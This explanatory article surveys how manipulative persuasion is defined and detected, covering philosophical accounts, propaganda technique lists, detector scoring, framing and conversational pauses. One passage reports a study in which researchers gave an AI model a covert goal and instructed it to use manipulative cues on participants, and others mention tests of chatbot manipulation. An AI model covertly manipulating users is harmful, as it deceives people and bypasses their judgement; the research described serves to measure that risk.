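# Detecting manipulative persuasion in speech and text

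## What makes persuasion manipulative, and what can a detector observe?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what other people believe, feel or do by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits a weakness in it, often covertly. Politicians, advertisers, fraudsters and family members practise it, using loaded words, selective facts, false deadlines, pauses and tones of voice. Writers on politics have discussed such methods since ancient Greece, and Machiavelli recommended some of them, but philosophers seldom studied everyday manipulation as a separate subject until recent decades. Computer scientists took it up even later. Some build software that searches text or recorded speech for manipulation, and others test whether AI systems manipulate their users. Both groups need a definition of manipulation, but philosophers have not agreed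 on one.

Suppose a seller visits a family at home and offers a £90 repair plan for their boiler. In the figures pitch, the seller explains that three in ten boilers of this model need a repair within five years, that the usual bill is £400, and that the plan covers it. The family can check these figures and compare the £90 price with an average repair cost of £120. In the January pitch, the seller says, "You've got little ones, haven't you? Picture them in January with no heating. Nearly every parent on this road has signed, and I can only hold the price until I leave." In fact, few of the neighbours have signed, and the price is the same every day. The plan is a reasonable buy either way, so the quality of the product can't explain what is wrong with the January pitch.

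Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish a broad sense of "persuasion", which covers nearly every way of changing a mind, from a narrow one, which covers only giving reasons that the other person can weigh. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the narrow sense and so contrasts persuasion with manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, use the broad sense and treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion. The difference is only verbal, and calling the narrow sense "rational persuasion" removes it. The figures pitch is rational persuasion, the January pitch is manipulation, and both are persuasion in the broad sense. A seller who threatened to smash the boiler would instead be using coercion, which takes away a person's acceptable options but leaves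 their judgement intact.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is too narrow on a strict reading and too broad on a loose one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) discusses both. The strict reading fits subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it, where a hidden message makes someone buy a product without thinking. But it leaves out guilt trips, which people commonly call manipulative even though they do not stop anyone from thinking. The loose reading counts any non-rational influence on a decision, which is close to the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". It would include graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body and wearing a good suit to an interview, since both work on the feelings, but few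 people would call either one manipulation.

Several philosophers have tried to save the idea by arguing that manipulation damages reasoning instead of skipping it. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use the target's own capacity to respond to reasons to make that capacity fail. This fits the January pitch fairly well, because the parents reason sensibly from a deadline that does not exist. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "reason" has many meanings (moral, prudential, objective, subjective), and the account is hard to test until someone picks one.

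A narrower version treats secrecy as essential. The political theorist Alan Ware proposed something like it in 1981, and its most influential form comes from Susser and colleagues, who define manipulation as deliberately imposing hidden influence on another person's decisions. In one of their examples, you plan to spend the evening drinking although you agree that you shouldn't. Your friends know you worry about your weight, so they post articles online about the calories in alcohol, expecting you to see them, and you stay sober. The articles may be accurate and the decision is a better one, but Susser and colleagues say your friends manipulated you, because you thought the decision was your own when they had arranged it.

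The standard counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden is the open guilt trip. Barnhill's conference draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* describes a father who wants his daughter to cancel a holiday in Brazil because it costs too much. He tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear. She may see what he is doing and cancel anyway. Susser and colleagues reply to such cases that someone who sees the influence can weigh it like any other consideration. On their view, the father coerced her if she could not resist, and if she could resist but gave in, she acted for bad reasons. This reply is consistent, but it stretches "coercion" to cover a weekend of guilt-tripping, and it implies that a father whom most people would readily call manipulative is not.

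In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) sets out what philosophers now call the trickery account. It describes a person as having three psychological levers, belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. On this account, a person acts manipulatively when he tries to move someone's levers away from those settings. The seller in the January pitch does this by encouraging both a false belief about the neighbours and a fear larger than the risk deserves.

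Noggle judges whether a state is faulty by the influencer's own standard. He argues that just as a liar asserts what he himself disbelieves, even if it happens to be true, a manipulator pushes people towards a state he himself regards as faulty. A seller who sincerely believed that a cold house endangered the children, and who described it vividly so that the parents would take the danger seriously, would not be manipulating them. Noggle accepts the awkward result that a sincere advertiser with absurd beliefs is not a manipulator either. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which a sincere influencer can still be manipulative.

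*Interpersonal Manipulation*, a later philosophical paper, describes the trickery account as very influential, but the account seems to miss some kinds of manipulation, such as nagging and peer pressure, which need not give anyone a false belief or misplaced emotion. Barnhill thinks it also includes things that aren't manipulation. In one of her invented cases, a political adviser tells a president that tough-looking policies, including the invasion of a country, will win him re-election. The president's motives become worse than they ought to be, and the adviser knows it, but this looks to Barnhill like ordinary (if appalling) advice. She therefore adds the condition that the lapse must be of a kind that usually goes against the target's own interests, or is likely to in the circumstances. On this view, manipulators get people to give in to a weakness. She also stipulates that lying and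 intimidation don't count as manipulation, and concedes that readers may find this ad hoc.

The fourth account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version in their 1986 book on informed consent. Their example is a patient who takes a drug, unconvinced that it is the best course, because the doctor has made it clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses. "Until I leave" puts similar pressure on the boiler family. But Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, manipulates Othello without pressuring him, by planting a handkerchief to make him suspect his wife. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the account claim only that pressure is one way of manipulating. Even that claim may be too broad. Barnhill imagines two shoppers who grab the same coat at a clearance sale. One glares and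 says "Let it go, or you'll be sorry!", and the other lets go despite not believing the threat. The pressure works, but Barnhill considers it intimidation rather than manipulation.

Some philosophers use an either-or definition. In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. This covers more cases but doesn't explain why two such different things share a name. Noggle's 2025 answer is that trickery and pressure both induce a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, and pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. Others doubt that any definition will work. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation has many typical features, none of them necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen suspects something similar in *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the opening chapter of his book on manipulation. Barnhill admits she is tempted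 by Ackerman's view and says she will adopt it once readers have produced enough counterexamples to her own definition.

Computing researchers also disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, includes covertness in its definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a common expert usage in which the target lacks full awareness or understanding. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says manipulation is often, but not always, covert, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists features such as a concealed aim and the exploitation of vulnerabilities without requiring all of them. Researchers who built detectors on these different definitions could disagree about the father and his daughter's holiday without either side making a mistake. The looser wording, "often covertly", has the advantage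 of including guilt trips and nagging that are done openly.

### What the words and the sound leave out

A detector receives a transcript or a recording. Most of what the four accounts turn on lies outside it.

Intent is hard for an observer to establish. Noggle gives the example of Smith, who has made Jones angry. To decide whether Smith acted manipulatively, an observer would need to know how much anger Smith thinks the situation warrants, how angry he believes Jones already is, and what he expects his own words to do. The same applies to the boiler seller, with fear in place of anger. Noggle concludes that close friends and relatives are best placed to judge, and that outsiders can seldom be sure about a stranger. This is a problem for automatic screening, which nearly always deals with strangers.

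Whether a claim is true is no easier to detect. "Nearly every parent on this road has signed" reads the same whether it is accurate or invented, and only the company's sales records or a visit to the road would show which it is. Accurate claims may also be manipulative. The state of Minnesota once told its citizens, correctly, that 90 per cent of them paid their taxes, hoping to get the rest to pay. Susser and colleagues call this plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state conveyed the figure, because the state may have hidden its purpose.

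The message also doesn't show its effect on the listener. Susser and colleagues call manipulation a "success concept", meaning that a seller has manipulated a family only if the attempt affected their decision. The recording of the pitch is the same whether they sign or refuse. Because evidence of effects is hard to get, Susser and colleagues turn to "manipulative practices", which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Such practices are probably the most that a detector could identify from the message alone.

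Whether a tactic is manipulative also depends on the setting. In Barnhill's example, someone selling a house bakes cookies before a viewing to make buyers keener, and a baker puts a fresh batch in an open window for the same reason. She calls only the house seller's tactic manipulation, since a nice smell is a poor reason to buy a house but a good reason to buy a cookie. She draws a similar contrast between her guilt trip example and a father who makes his daughter feel guilty about money she has embezzled until she returns it. The father is not manipulating her, because he thinks the guilt is deserved.

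Technique does survive in the text or the sound. Noggle mentions loaded language, code words, leading questions and "certain tones of voice" as ways to plant an impression without asserting anything. A detector can look for these and infer manipulation from them. He also warns against defining manipulation by them, because any list of inherently manipulative techniques will include things that people also do honestly. Some computing research defines it that way anyway. *SafePersuasion* (Kong, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) classes scarcity, social conformity and appeals to negative emotion as manipulation by category. Such a scheme would catch the January pitch, but it could also catch a seller who truthfully told the family, for their benefit, that the price goes up on Friday. Techniques are better treated as evidence of manipulation, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often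 honest persuaders use them too.

If manipulation requires intent, it is unclear whether software can manipulate. Suppose the boiler company lets software try thousands of sales messages and keep whichever sell best. The software might settle on false deadlines although nobody chose them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several possible responses. One could drop the requirement of intent, keep it and deny that software manipulates, or speak of manipulation in a looser sense. Michael Klenk proposes that an influencer manipulates by disregarding whether the method reveals any reasons to the target, and software that optimises for sales alone seems to fit that description. One could also blame a designer who took too little care. Anyone who wants to call the software manipulative has to take a position in this dispute, though a detector can mark the techniques without one.

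### Four questions about one message

People who argue about whether a message "is manipulative" may be asking any of four questions, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. **Is a technique present?** A careful reader or listener with a list of definitions can often answer from the message alone. The January pitch contains an appeal to fear, an appeal to what the neighbours do, and a deadline.
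2. **Is its use manipulative here?** This needs facts about the world and the setting: whether the deadline is real, and how likely the boiler is to fail.
3. **Did it change anyone's mind?** This needs a comparison with similar people who did not hear the pitch, since the family might have signed anyway.
4. **Did the speaker mean it to work that way?** The best evidence lies elsewhere, in a sales manual, say, or a confession.

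The answers can easily differ within a single case. If the family laughs at an invented deadline, the technique was present, its use was manipulative and the seller intended it, but no one's mind changed. A new recruit who read the same script believing every word would not be manipulating the family on Noggle's account, though whoever wrote the script might be.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind counted manipulative cues in conversations with an AI model and separately measured how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. Across nine studies, 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India gave an opinion about public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either discussed the topic with the model or read a set of information cards, and gave their opinion again. The researchers gave the model a covert goal. In one condition they also told it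 to use specific manipulative cues, and in another they left out that instruction and told it not to deceive anyone. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the size of the change.

That is a direct reason not to infer an answer to the third question from an answer to the first. The researchers' name for their measure of change reflects a subtler one. They called it "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because honest arguments in the same conversation might have moved a participant. The researchers knew the aim behind the messages because they had written the model's instructions, but hardly anyone outside a laboratory can know the aim that way.

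### The tasks and the scores

Researchers set detectors three main tasks. In the yes-or-no task, the detector decides whether a whole message is manipulative, or whether it contains any technique at all. These are different questions, so the instructions should specify which one is meant. In the technique task, it names the techniques, which for the January pitch might be fear, social conformity and scarcity. In the span task, it marks the exact words that carry a technique, such as "I can only hold the price until I leave". Human annotators do the same tasks, and researchers score the detector against their answers. AcaWiki's *Believe me—We can do this!*, a summary of an older study of blogs, describes annotators marking the smallest stretch of text that contained a tactic. Spans are harder to score because someone must decide how much credit a partial overlap deserves.

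This example uses invented counts to illustrate the scores. Human judges have already labelled 200 sales messages, and a detector gives a yes or no to each.

| | Judges: manipulative | Judges: not manipulative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Detector does not flag it | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The 30 correct flags are true positives (TP) and the 20 mistaken ones are false positives (FP). The 10 misses are false negatives (FN), and the 140 messages that the detector rightly left alone are true negatives (TN). Then:

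- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 30/50 = 0.60, the share of flags that are right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 30/40 = 0.75, the share of manipulative messages that the detector finds.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP) = 140/160 = 0.875, the share of innocent messages that it leaves alone.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.90/1.35 ≈ 0.67.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a detector needs to do well on both to get a high F1. True negatives do not affect F1, which would still be 0.67 if the detector had correctly ignored 14,000 non-manipulative messages instead of 140. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 170/200, or 0.85, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 0.80 on these messages. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common manipulation is in the material. If recall and specificity stay fixed while manipulation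 becomes rarer, precision falls.

When a detector must identify several techniques, researchers can average the F1 scores for each technique (macro-F1) or compute one F1 from the pooled counts (micro-F1). A detector that handles common techniques well and rare ones badly will score higher on micro-F1 than on macro-F1.

Kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. The same table will serve, if the detector's answers are now a second person's labels. The two agree on 85 per cent of the messages. But one says "manipulative" 25 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, so two people labelling at random at those rates would both say "manipulative" on 0.25 × 0.20 = 5 per cent of messages and both say "not" on 0.75 × 0.80 = 60 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 0.65, and

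kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters with real labels too. Kong and colleagues report that their two annotators agreed 85 to 89 per cent of the time, but their kappa was 0.69 to 0.71.

All of these scores are calculated as if the human labels were correct. If the judges never learned whether the boiler company's deadline was real, a detector with perfect precision and recall has only matched their guess. High kappa doesn't rule out a wrong guess, since two annotators who have read the same words and know nothing else about the company can easily make the same mistake.

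## Which devices of wording and framing are used to manipulate?

Most lists of persuasion techniques in current research descend from the Institute for Propaganda Analysis' *How to Detect Propaganda*, a newsletter article of November 1937 that describes seven devices. Name calling gives a person or an idea a bad label, such as "heretic" or "red", so that people condemn it without looking at the evidence. Glittering generalities use "virtue words" such as freedom and honour to make people approve just as uncritically. Transfer uses the prestige of a church or a flag, and a testimonial uses someone's endorsement. Politicians use the plain-folks device when they pitch hay in front of reporters. Card stacking covers lies, distortions and omissions, and the band wagon device urges people to join in because everyone else has.

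Sproule (2001), in *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices*, credits the unsigned article to Clyde Miller, a journalist who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College. His earlier version had six devices, without plain folks and with "flag waving" in place of transfer. Teachers liked the scheme because a fourteen-year-old could follow it, and within a few years an estimated one million American schoolchildren were using the Institute's approach. Pupils at a Bronx high school wrote a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices". Social scientists were less enthusiastic, partly because the seven categories overlapped, which made them unsuitable for counting.

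Computer scientists who wanted to train software needed categories that people could count. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) lists 18 techniques, limited to those that appear in journalism and that a reader can judge without looking anything up. This ruled out card stacking, since nobody can tell from an article alone which facts its writer left out. Two parts of card stacking, exaggeration and the red herring, are listed as separate techniques. The list includes the testimonial under "appeal to authority" and leaves out plain folks.

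The old and new lists can classify the same sentence differently. When Al Smith attacked President Roosevelt with the line "There can be only one capital, Washington or Moscow", the Institute classified it as name calling because it implied that Roosevelt was a communist. An annotator today would probably label it a false dilemma.

The number of techniques on a list depends mostly on how finely someone divides them. Later lists had 14 in 2020, 23 in 2023 and 25 in 2025. Researchers added some techniques because they kept finding them in news articles. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026), a collection of labelled Arabic and English texts, still uses the list of 23. Other writers have counted as many as 89 techniques, but *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues, 2020) treats the longer lists as subdivisions of Miller's seven. That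 view is easy to defend because one of the seven covers "all the arts of deception".

### The six groups

The list of 25 techniques comes from *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025), the report on a competition in which research teams tested detectors on parliamentary debates and social media posts. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) defines each technique and sorts them into six groups. The examples below are invented, and all concern a town council that wants to charge drivers £6 to enter the centre.

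| Group | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | name calling, guilt by association, casting doubt, appeal to hypocrisy, questioning the reputation | "Councillor Reed couldn't run a cake stall, so why trust her with this?" |
| Justification | flag-waving, appeals to authority, popularity, values, and fear or prejudice | "Every other town in the county charges drivers, so we should too." |
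| Simplification | causal oversimplification, consequential oversimplification, false dilemma, false equivalence | "Trade fell after the bus lane opened, so the bus lane killed it." |
| Distraction | straw man, whataboutism, red herring, appeal to pity | "You oppose the charge, so you must be happy for children to breathe fumes." |
| Call | slogans, conversation killers, appeal to time | "Clean air now!" |
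| Manipulative wording | loaded language, obfuscation, exaggeration or minimisation, repetition | "The council plans to bleed motorists dry." |

An attack on reputation gives an audience a reason to stop listening to someone. Nobody can check every claim, so people sensibly consider who is making it, and the attacker relies on that habit to make a person's faults seem like faults in their argument. Two forms of this attack are casting doubt, which targets someone's competence, and questioning the reputation, which targets their morals. Questioning the reputation is also known as poisoning the well, because a speaker can do it before an opponent speaks.

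Justification is closest to ordinary argument, because the speaker offers support for a claim. The support is something the audience already trusts, values or fears, and that feeling carries over to the claim. This is roughly what Miller meant by transfer.

Simplification gives the audience less to think about. The speaker names only one cause, offers only two options, or claims that one small step leads inevitably to disaster. To see what is wrong, the audience has to supply the missing causes or options. Distraction shifts attention to a different question. In a long debate, a change of subject can feel relevant, and the audience may forget the old point while considering the new one. An appeal to pity distracts through sympathy, as when a lawyer asks for an acquittal because the defendant has ten children.

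A call contains no argument to assess. A slogan is easy to remember, and a conversation killer such as "you can't change human nature" makes anyone who keeps arguing look naive. In an appeal to time, the speaker says people should act because the time is right. A false deadline like the boiler seller's is a cruder version of this.

Manipulative wording influences how people feel about a claim before they have weighed it. "Charge drivers £6" and "bleed motorists dry" may describe the same policy, but the second phrase also condemns it. Repetition has a different effect, which psychologists have often found: people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have encountered it before. "Manipulative wording" is an unfortunate name for this group of devices, because it builds an accusation into what is meant to be a description.

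Some of these devices are hard to tell apart. In *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation*, Stefanovitch and Piskorski (2023) compared the labels of about 40 annotators who had used the list of 23 and found that they often confused loaded language with name calling, and casting doubt with questioning the reputation.

### Manipulation in private

Few of these labels would help someone describe a quarrel at home. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MentalManip*, studied conversations between pairs of film characters and used a different list of 11 techniques, inspired by the psychologist George K. Simon's work on manipulative people. Five of them are ways of escaping a complaint:

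- denial, which includes pretending not to understand what the other person is upset about
- evasion, or giving vague and irrelevant answers
- feigning innocence, by implying that any harm was an accident
- rationalisation, or making excuses
- playing the victim.

Another four put pressure on the listener: shaming or belittling them, intimidating them with veiled threats, making a show of anger, and accusing them of being selfish or uncaring. Playing the servant means presenting a selfish aim as service to a noble cause. The last technique, persuasion or seduction, covers charm, emotional appeals and even logical reasoning, if the speaker uses them to lower the listener's defences.

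Wang and colleagues also label the weakness that the manipulator exploits, with five options: naivety, dependency, low self-esteem, a tendency to take too much blame, and a habit of finding good reasons for other people's hurtful behaviour. The public lists have no equivalent, most likely because the audiences differ. A newspaper columnist addresses thousands of strangers and has to appeal to something they share, such as a nation or a fear of crime, whereas someone arguing with a partner knows what that person feels guilty about. Private arguments are also often about the speaker's own behaviour, which would explain why so many of the private techniques are ways of avoiding blame. One phrase that Wang and colleagues used to search film scripts, "You are too sensitive", would be out of place in an editorial. Anger also has more force when the listener has to keep living with the speaker.

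The lists differ partly because of choices their compilers made. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues included only techniques they expected to find in journalism, while Wang and colleagues started from a psychologist's account of difficult people. In practice, public and private manipulation overlap. A minister who responds to a scandal by complaining about a hostile press is playing the victim, and evasion in a conversation at home is much like a red herring in parliament.

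The two traditions also label things in a different order. In MentalManip, Wang and colleagues' annotators first decide whether a conversation is manipulative and only then say how, so each technique label presupposes a judgement of manipulation. This is why the list can sensibly include "logical reasoning". In ProBel the techniques are identified first, and a text counts as propagandistic if it contains even one. A label from the public lists is therefore at most evidence of manipulation.

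### Framing

Framing means presenting the same facts in a way that favours one response. In the best-known demonstration, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another of 155 read them described as deaths.

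| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 people are saved, 400 die, so the two sure options describe the same outcome, and so do the two gambles. The gamble also saves 1/3 × 600 = 200 people on average, so neither programme is expected to save more lives. Yet most students chose the sure option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and the gamble when they were described as deaths.

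Tversky and Kahneman explained this with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life matters a little less than the one before. In a later paper they estimated that the felt value of a gain of x is about x^0.88. Saving 200 people for certain then has a value of 200^0.88 ≈ 106, and a one-third chance of saving 600 has a value of 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93, so the sure option is more attractive. With deaths the same curve applies to losses. Losing 400 for certain feels like a loss of 400^0.88 ≈ 195, against 2/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 186 for the gamble, so the gamble seems less bad. (This leaves out the theory's adjustment for how people perceive probabilities.)

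The effect has replicated well, though at a smaller size, and few findings about wording are as secure. In the Many Labs project, Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the problem in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants in total and found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original. An effect of 0.6 is roughly the difference between 64 per cent of people choosing the sure option under one wording and 36 per cent under the other. Alexandra Steiger and Anton Kühberger (2018) reanalysed the older published studies with a correction for publication bias and got 0.52.

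Psychologists are less sure why this framing effect happens. David Mandel argued in 2014 that "200 people will be saved" can be read as "at least 200", in which case the two sure options are not equivalent. When he wrote "exactly 200", the effect disappeared. But Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin (2016) reported that it persisted even after they spelled out the meaning. The dispute matters for deciding whether such a frame is manipulative. If readers are drawing a reasonable inference from ambiguous words, the wording has misinformed them, but if they understand both versions perfectly and still choose differently, it has exploited a weakness in their judgement.

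Political scientists call wordings like these equivalency frames and distinguish them from emphasis frames, in which a speaker selects different facts or considerations. The boiler seller from the first section could use equivalent frames by saying either that three in ten boilers need a repair or that seven in ten don't. Talking about the repair bill instead of a cold house in January would change the emphasis. Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley (1997) showed people one of two television news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. One treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Those who saw the free-speech report were more willing to let the Klan hold rallies.

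It is harder to say that those viewers reasoned badly. Free speech and public order are both relevant to whether the Klan should be allowed to march, and someone who has just heard about one of them may reasonably give it more weight. Every report has to leave something out, but emphasis becomes suspect when the speaker knows that an omitted fact would change the audience's mind. Readers cannot find that fact in the text itself. Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner (2022) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects shrank when people also met an opposing frame.

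Software for detecting frames nearly always looks for emphasis. *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023), a European Commission handbook for annotators, defines a frame as the perspective from which an article presents an issue. Annotators choose one or more of 15 frames, such as economic, morality, or health and safety, and apply them to the whole article instead of to a span. An article that said "200 saved" and one that said "400 will die" would presumably both get "health and safety". Neither phrase clearly matches any of the handbook's 25 persuasion techniques. An annotator who followed the handbook could therefore miss this difference in wording, which is the kind of framing with the best experimental support.

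### A paragraph, marked span by span

Here is an invented leaflet against the driving charge, with the spans that an annotator might mark in bold.

> Councillor Reed and her **anti-car zealots** want £6 from you every time you drive into town. They say it will clean up the air. **What about the council's own forty diesel vans?** **Even the traders' association, which knows the high street better than anyone, says the charge will hurt it.** **First it will be £6, then £12, and soon there won't be a shop left.** **You're either for the motorist or for the town hall.** **Keep our town moving!**

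| Span | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| anti-car zealots | name calling | It insults the supporters. "Zealots" is loaded too, but a loaded phrase that only characterises people goes under name calling. |
| What about the council's own forty diesel vans? | whataboutism or appeal to hypocrisy | Disputed (see below). |
| Even the traders' association … will hurt it. | appeal to authority | The writer leans on the association's standing. "The traders' association opposes the charge" would be ordinary sourcing. |
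| First it will be £6 … a shop left. | consequential oversimplification | Each step leads to a worse one, with no evidence for any of them. |
| You're either for the motorist or for the town hall. | false dilemma | It offers two sides where a resident might take neither, or both. |
| Keep our town moving! | slogan | It is short and memorable, and gives no reason. |

Two careful annotators could label the line about the vans differently. Piskorski and colleagues (2026) define whataboutism as attacking an argument by bringing in something irrelevant, and an appeal to hypocrisy as attacking a reputation by pointing to a double standard on the same or a closely related topic. One annotator could call the line whataboutism because the question was whether the charge would clean the air, and the vans have no bearing on that. The other could call it an appeal to hypocrisy because diesel vans are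 obviously relevant to air pollution, and the writer is calling the council hypocritical. Neither has clearly misread the definitions. Merging the 25 techniques into six groups would not settle the disagreement, because whataboutism belongs to distraction and the appeal to hypocrisy belongs to attack on reputation.

The most misleading words in the leaflet may be the unmarked ones at the end of its first sentence, "every time you drive into town". If the council charges drivers once a day, "every time" is an exaggeration, and if residents are exempt, most readers will never pay. An annotator can't mark an exemption that the leaflet doesn't mention, and shouldn't look it up. According to Stefanovitch and Piskorski, the guidelines for the 23-technique project strictly prohibited using background knowledge to decide what counted as a technique, and some of the media analysts among the annotators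 had trouble following this rule.

### Honest uses

Suppose an engineer warns a village that the dam above it may fail tonight and that everyone must leave now. An annotator could mark three techniques in what the engineer says: appealing to fear, presenting only one option and saying that the time to act has come. But if the dam really is failing, the villagers need to hear the warning.

Definitions of manipulative devices can also cover legitimate persuasion. Piskorski and colleagues say in the 2026 paper that citing a valid authority is not a fallacy, yet they give appeals to valid and invalid authorities the same label. Their example of an appeal to popularity is a Bulgarian politician citing a survey in which 78 per cent of citizens opposed sending weapons to Ukraine, though what citizens want is surely relevant in a parliament. Their example of an appeal to time includes the words "Now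 is the time to make real the promises of democracy", from Martin Luther King's speech at the 1963 March on Washington.

Much of the evidence that fear persuades also comes from messages that few people would call manipulative. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 papers on fear appeals, many of them about health, and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

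Miller's Institute met this objection during the Second World War. It analysed British propaganda as well as German, and the columnist Max Lerner complained that it was turning Americans into "amateur detectives" who suspected every effort to warn them about Hitler. As Sproule recounts, the Institute had always said that citizens must judge separately whether a piece of propaganda served a useful end. A passage from its 1939 book, reprinted in *The Iconography of Propaganda Analysis*, refers to "good and bad" users of the devices. But according to the 1937 article, technique matters even when the cause is good, because people don't want others to work on their emotions without their knowing. That worry is reasonable when the appeal is hidden, but it has less force against the dam engineer, whose appeal to fear is obvious to everyone.

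One defense of the lists is that some techniques are faulty by definition. A straw man misrepresents what an opponent said, and a dilemma is false only if there is a third option. But a speaker can still commit either fault by honest mistake, and the defense is weaker in practice because annotators could not use background knowledge. Stefanovitch and Piskorski wanted them to look for patterns of reasoning in the text, and an either-or sentence has the same pattern whether or not a third option exists. The dam engineer's "leave or drown" could get the same label as the leaflet's choice between the motorist and the town hall.

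The techniques are also too common to be strong evidence of manipulation by themselves. Piskorski and colleagues chose debates on controversial topics for the 2026 corpus, and about half of the sentences from the Bulgarian and Polish parliaments contained at least one technique. It is unlikely that half of what those legislators said was manipulative. Labeling a technique is more useful for showing readers what to check, such as the size of the danger in an appeal to fear, the survey behind an appeal to popularity, or what the opponent actually said in the case of a straw man.

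## How do silence and timing influence an audience?

All the techniques on those lists consist of words, but people can also influence an audience by saying nothing or by choosing when to speak. The boiler seller from the first section could do this in at least four ways.

| Device | What the seller might do |
|---|---|
| Pause within a turn | Say "Picture them in January", stop for a second, then add "with no heating" |
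| Gap before a reply | Wait two seconds when a parent asks whether the neighbours have really signed |
| Refusal to speak on a matter | Decline to discuss how many claims the company turns down |
| Choice of when to speak or act | Call at teatime, when the parents are too busy to compare prices |

Pauses are part of paralanguage, which is everything in speech apart from the words, including loudness, pitch and pace. A strategic silence is a pause, or a refusal to speak on a matter, that is meant to influence an audience. A recording seldom shows whether a silence was deliberate, because people also stop talking to breathe, think or look for a word.

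### Short pauses

In the 1988 vice-presidential debate, Dan Quayle compared himself to John F. Kennedy. Lloyd Bentsen replied that he had known Kennedy, paused for 1.3 seconds, and then said Quayle was no Jack Kennedy. In *Talk Less*, an article on silence for lawyers, Rappaport (2017) argues that a pause gives listeners time to finish one thought or prepare for the next, so that they take part in the argument. This is plausible, but nobody knows how the audience would have reacted to Bentsen's line without the pause.

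The evidence about pauses in conversation is better. In November 2025, Alex Van Zant, Jonah Berger and two colleagues published some experiments and an analysis of customer-service calls. According to Schulich, the Toronto business school where one of them works, pauses of under three seconds made speakers seem more helpful, while long pauses tended to make a bad impression. Listeners often filled a short pause with a small sign of agreement, such as "yeah" or "uh-huh", and then thought better of the speaker.

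An early version of the work covered 189 calls to an American retailer. Software counted the silences of at least 0.3 seconds within each employee's turns, and customers rated how helpful the employee had been. Employees who paused more often got higher ratings. Customers were also more likely to say "okay" right after a turn with frequent pauses, but there was no detectable effect three or five turns later. The link between pauses and ratings was borderline (p = 0.053) until the researchers adjusted for 38 other features of the calls, so the experimental evidence is stronger.

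In one experiment, 217 people put together a puzzle by following instructions from a partner they could hear but not see. The partner worked for the researchers and read from a karaoke-style video that controlled the timing. Participants assented about 5.5 times when the partner paused every 7.5 seconds, and 9.7 times when the partner paused every 3.8 seconds. Frequent pausing also raised the partner's helpfulness rating by about 8 points out of 100, but only among the more engaged participants, who suggested their own solutions.

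The researchers think that people who hear themselves agreeing come to feel more positive about the speaker. A seller could exploit this by pausing after every claim to get a "yeah" that only means "I'm listening". But an employee who pauses so that a customer can keep up would sound much the same. The researchers measured how helpful the speaker seemed, so their results don't show whether pauses make anyone accept bad advice.

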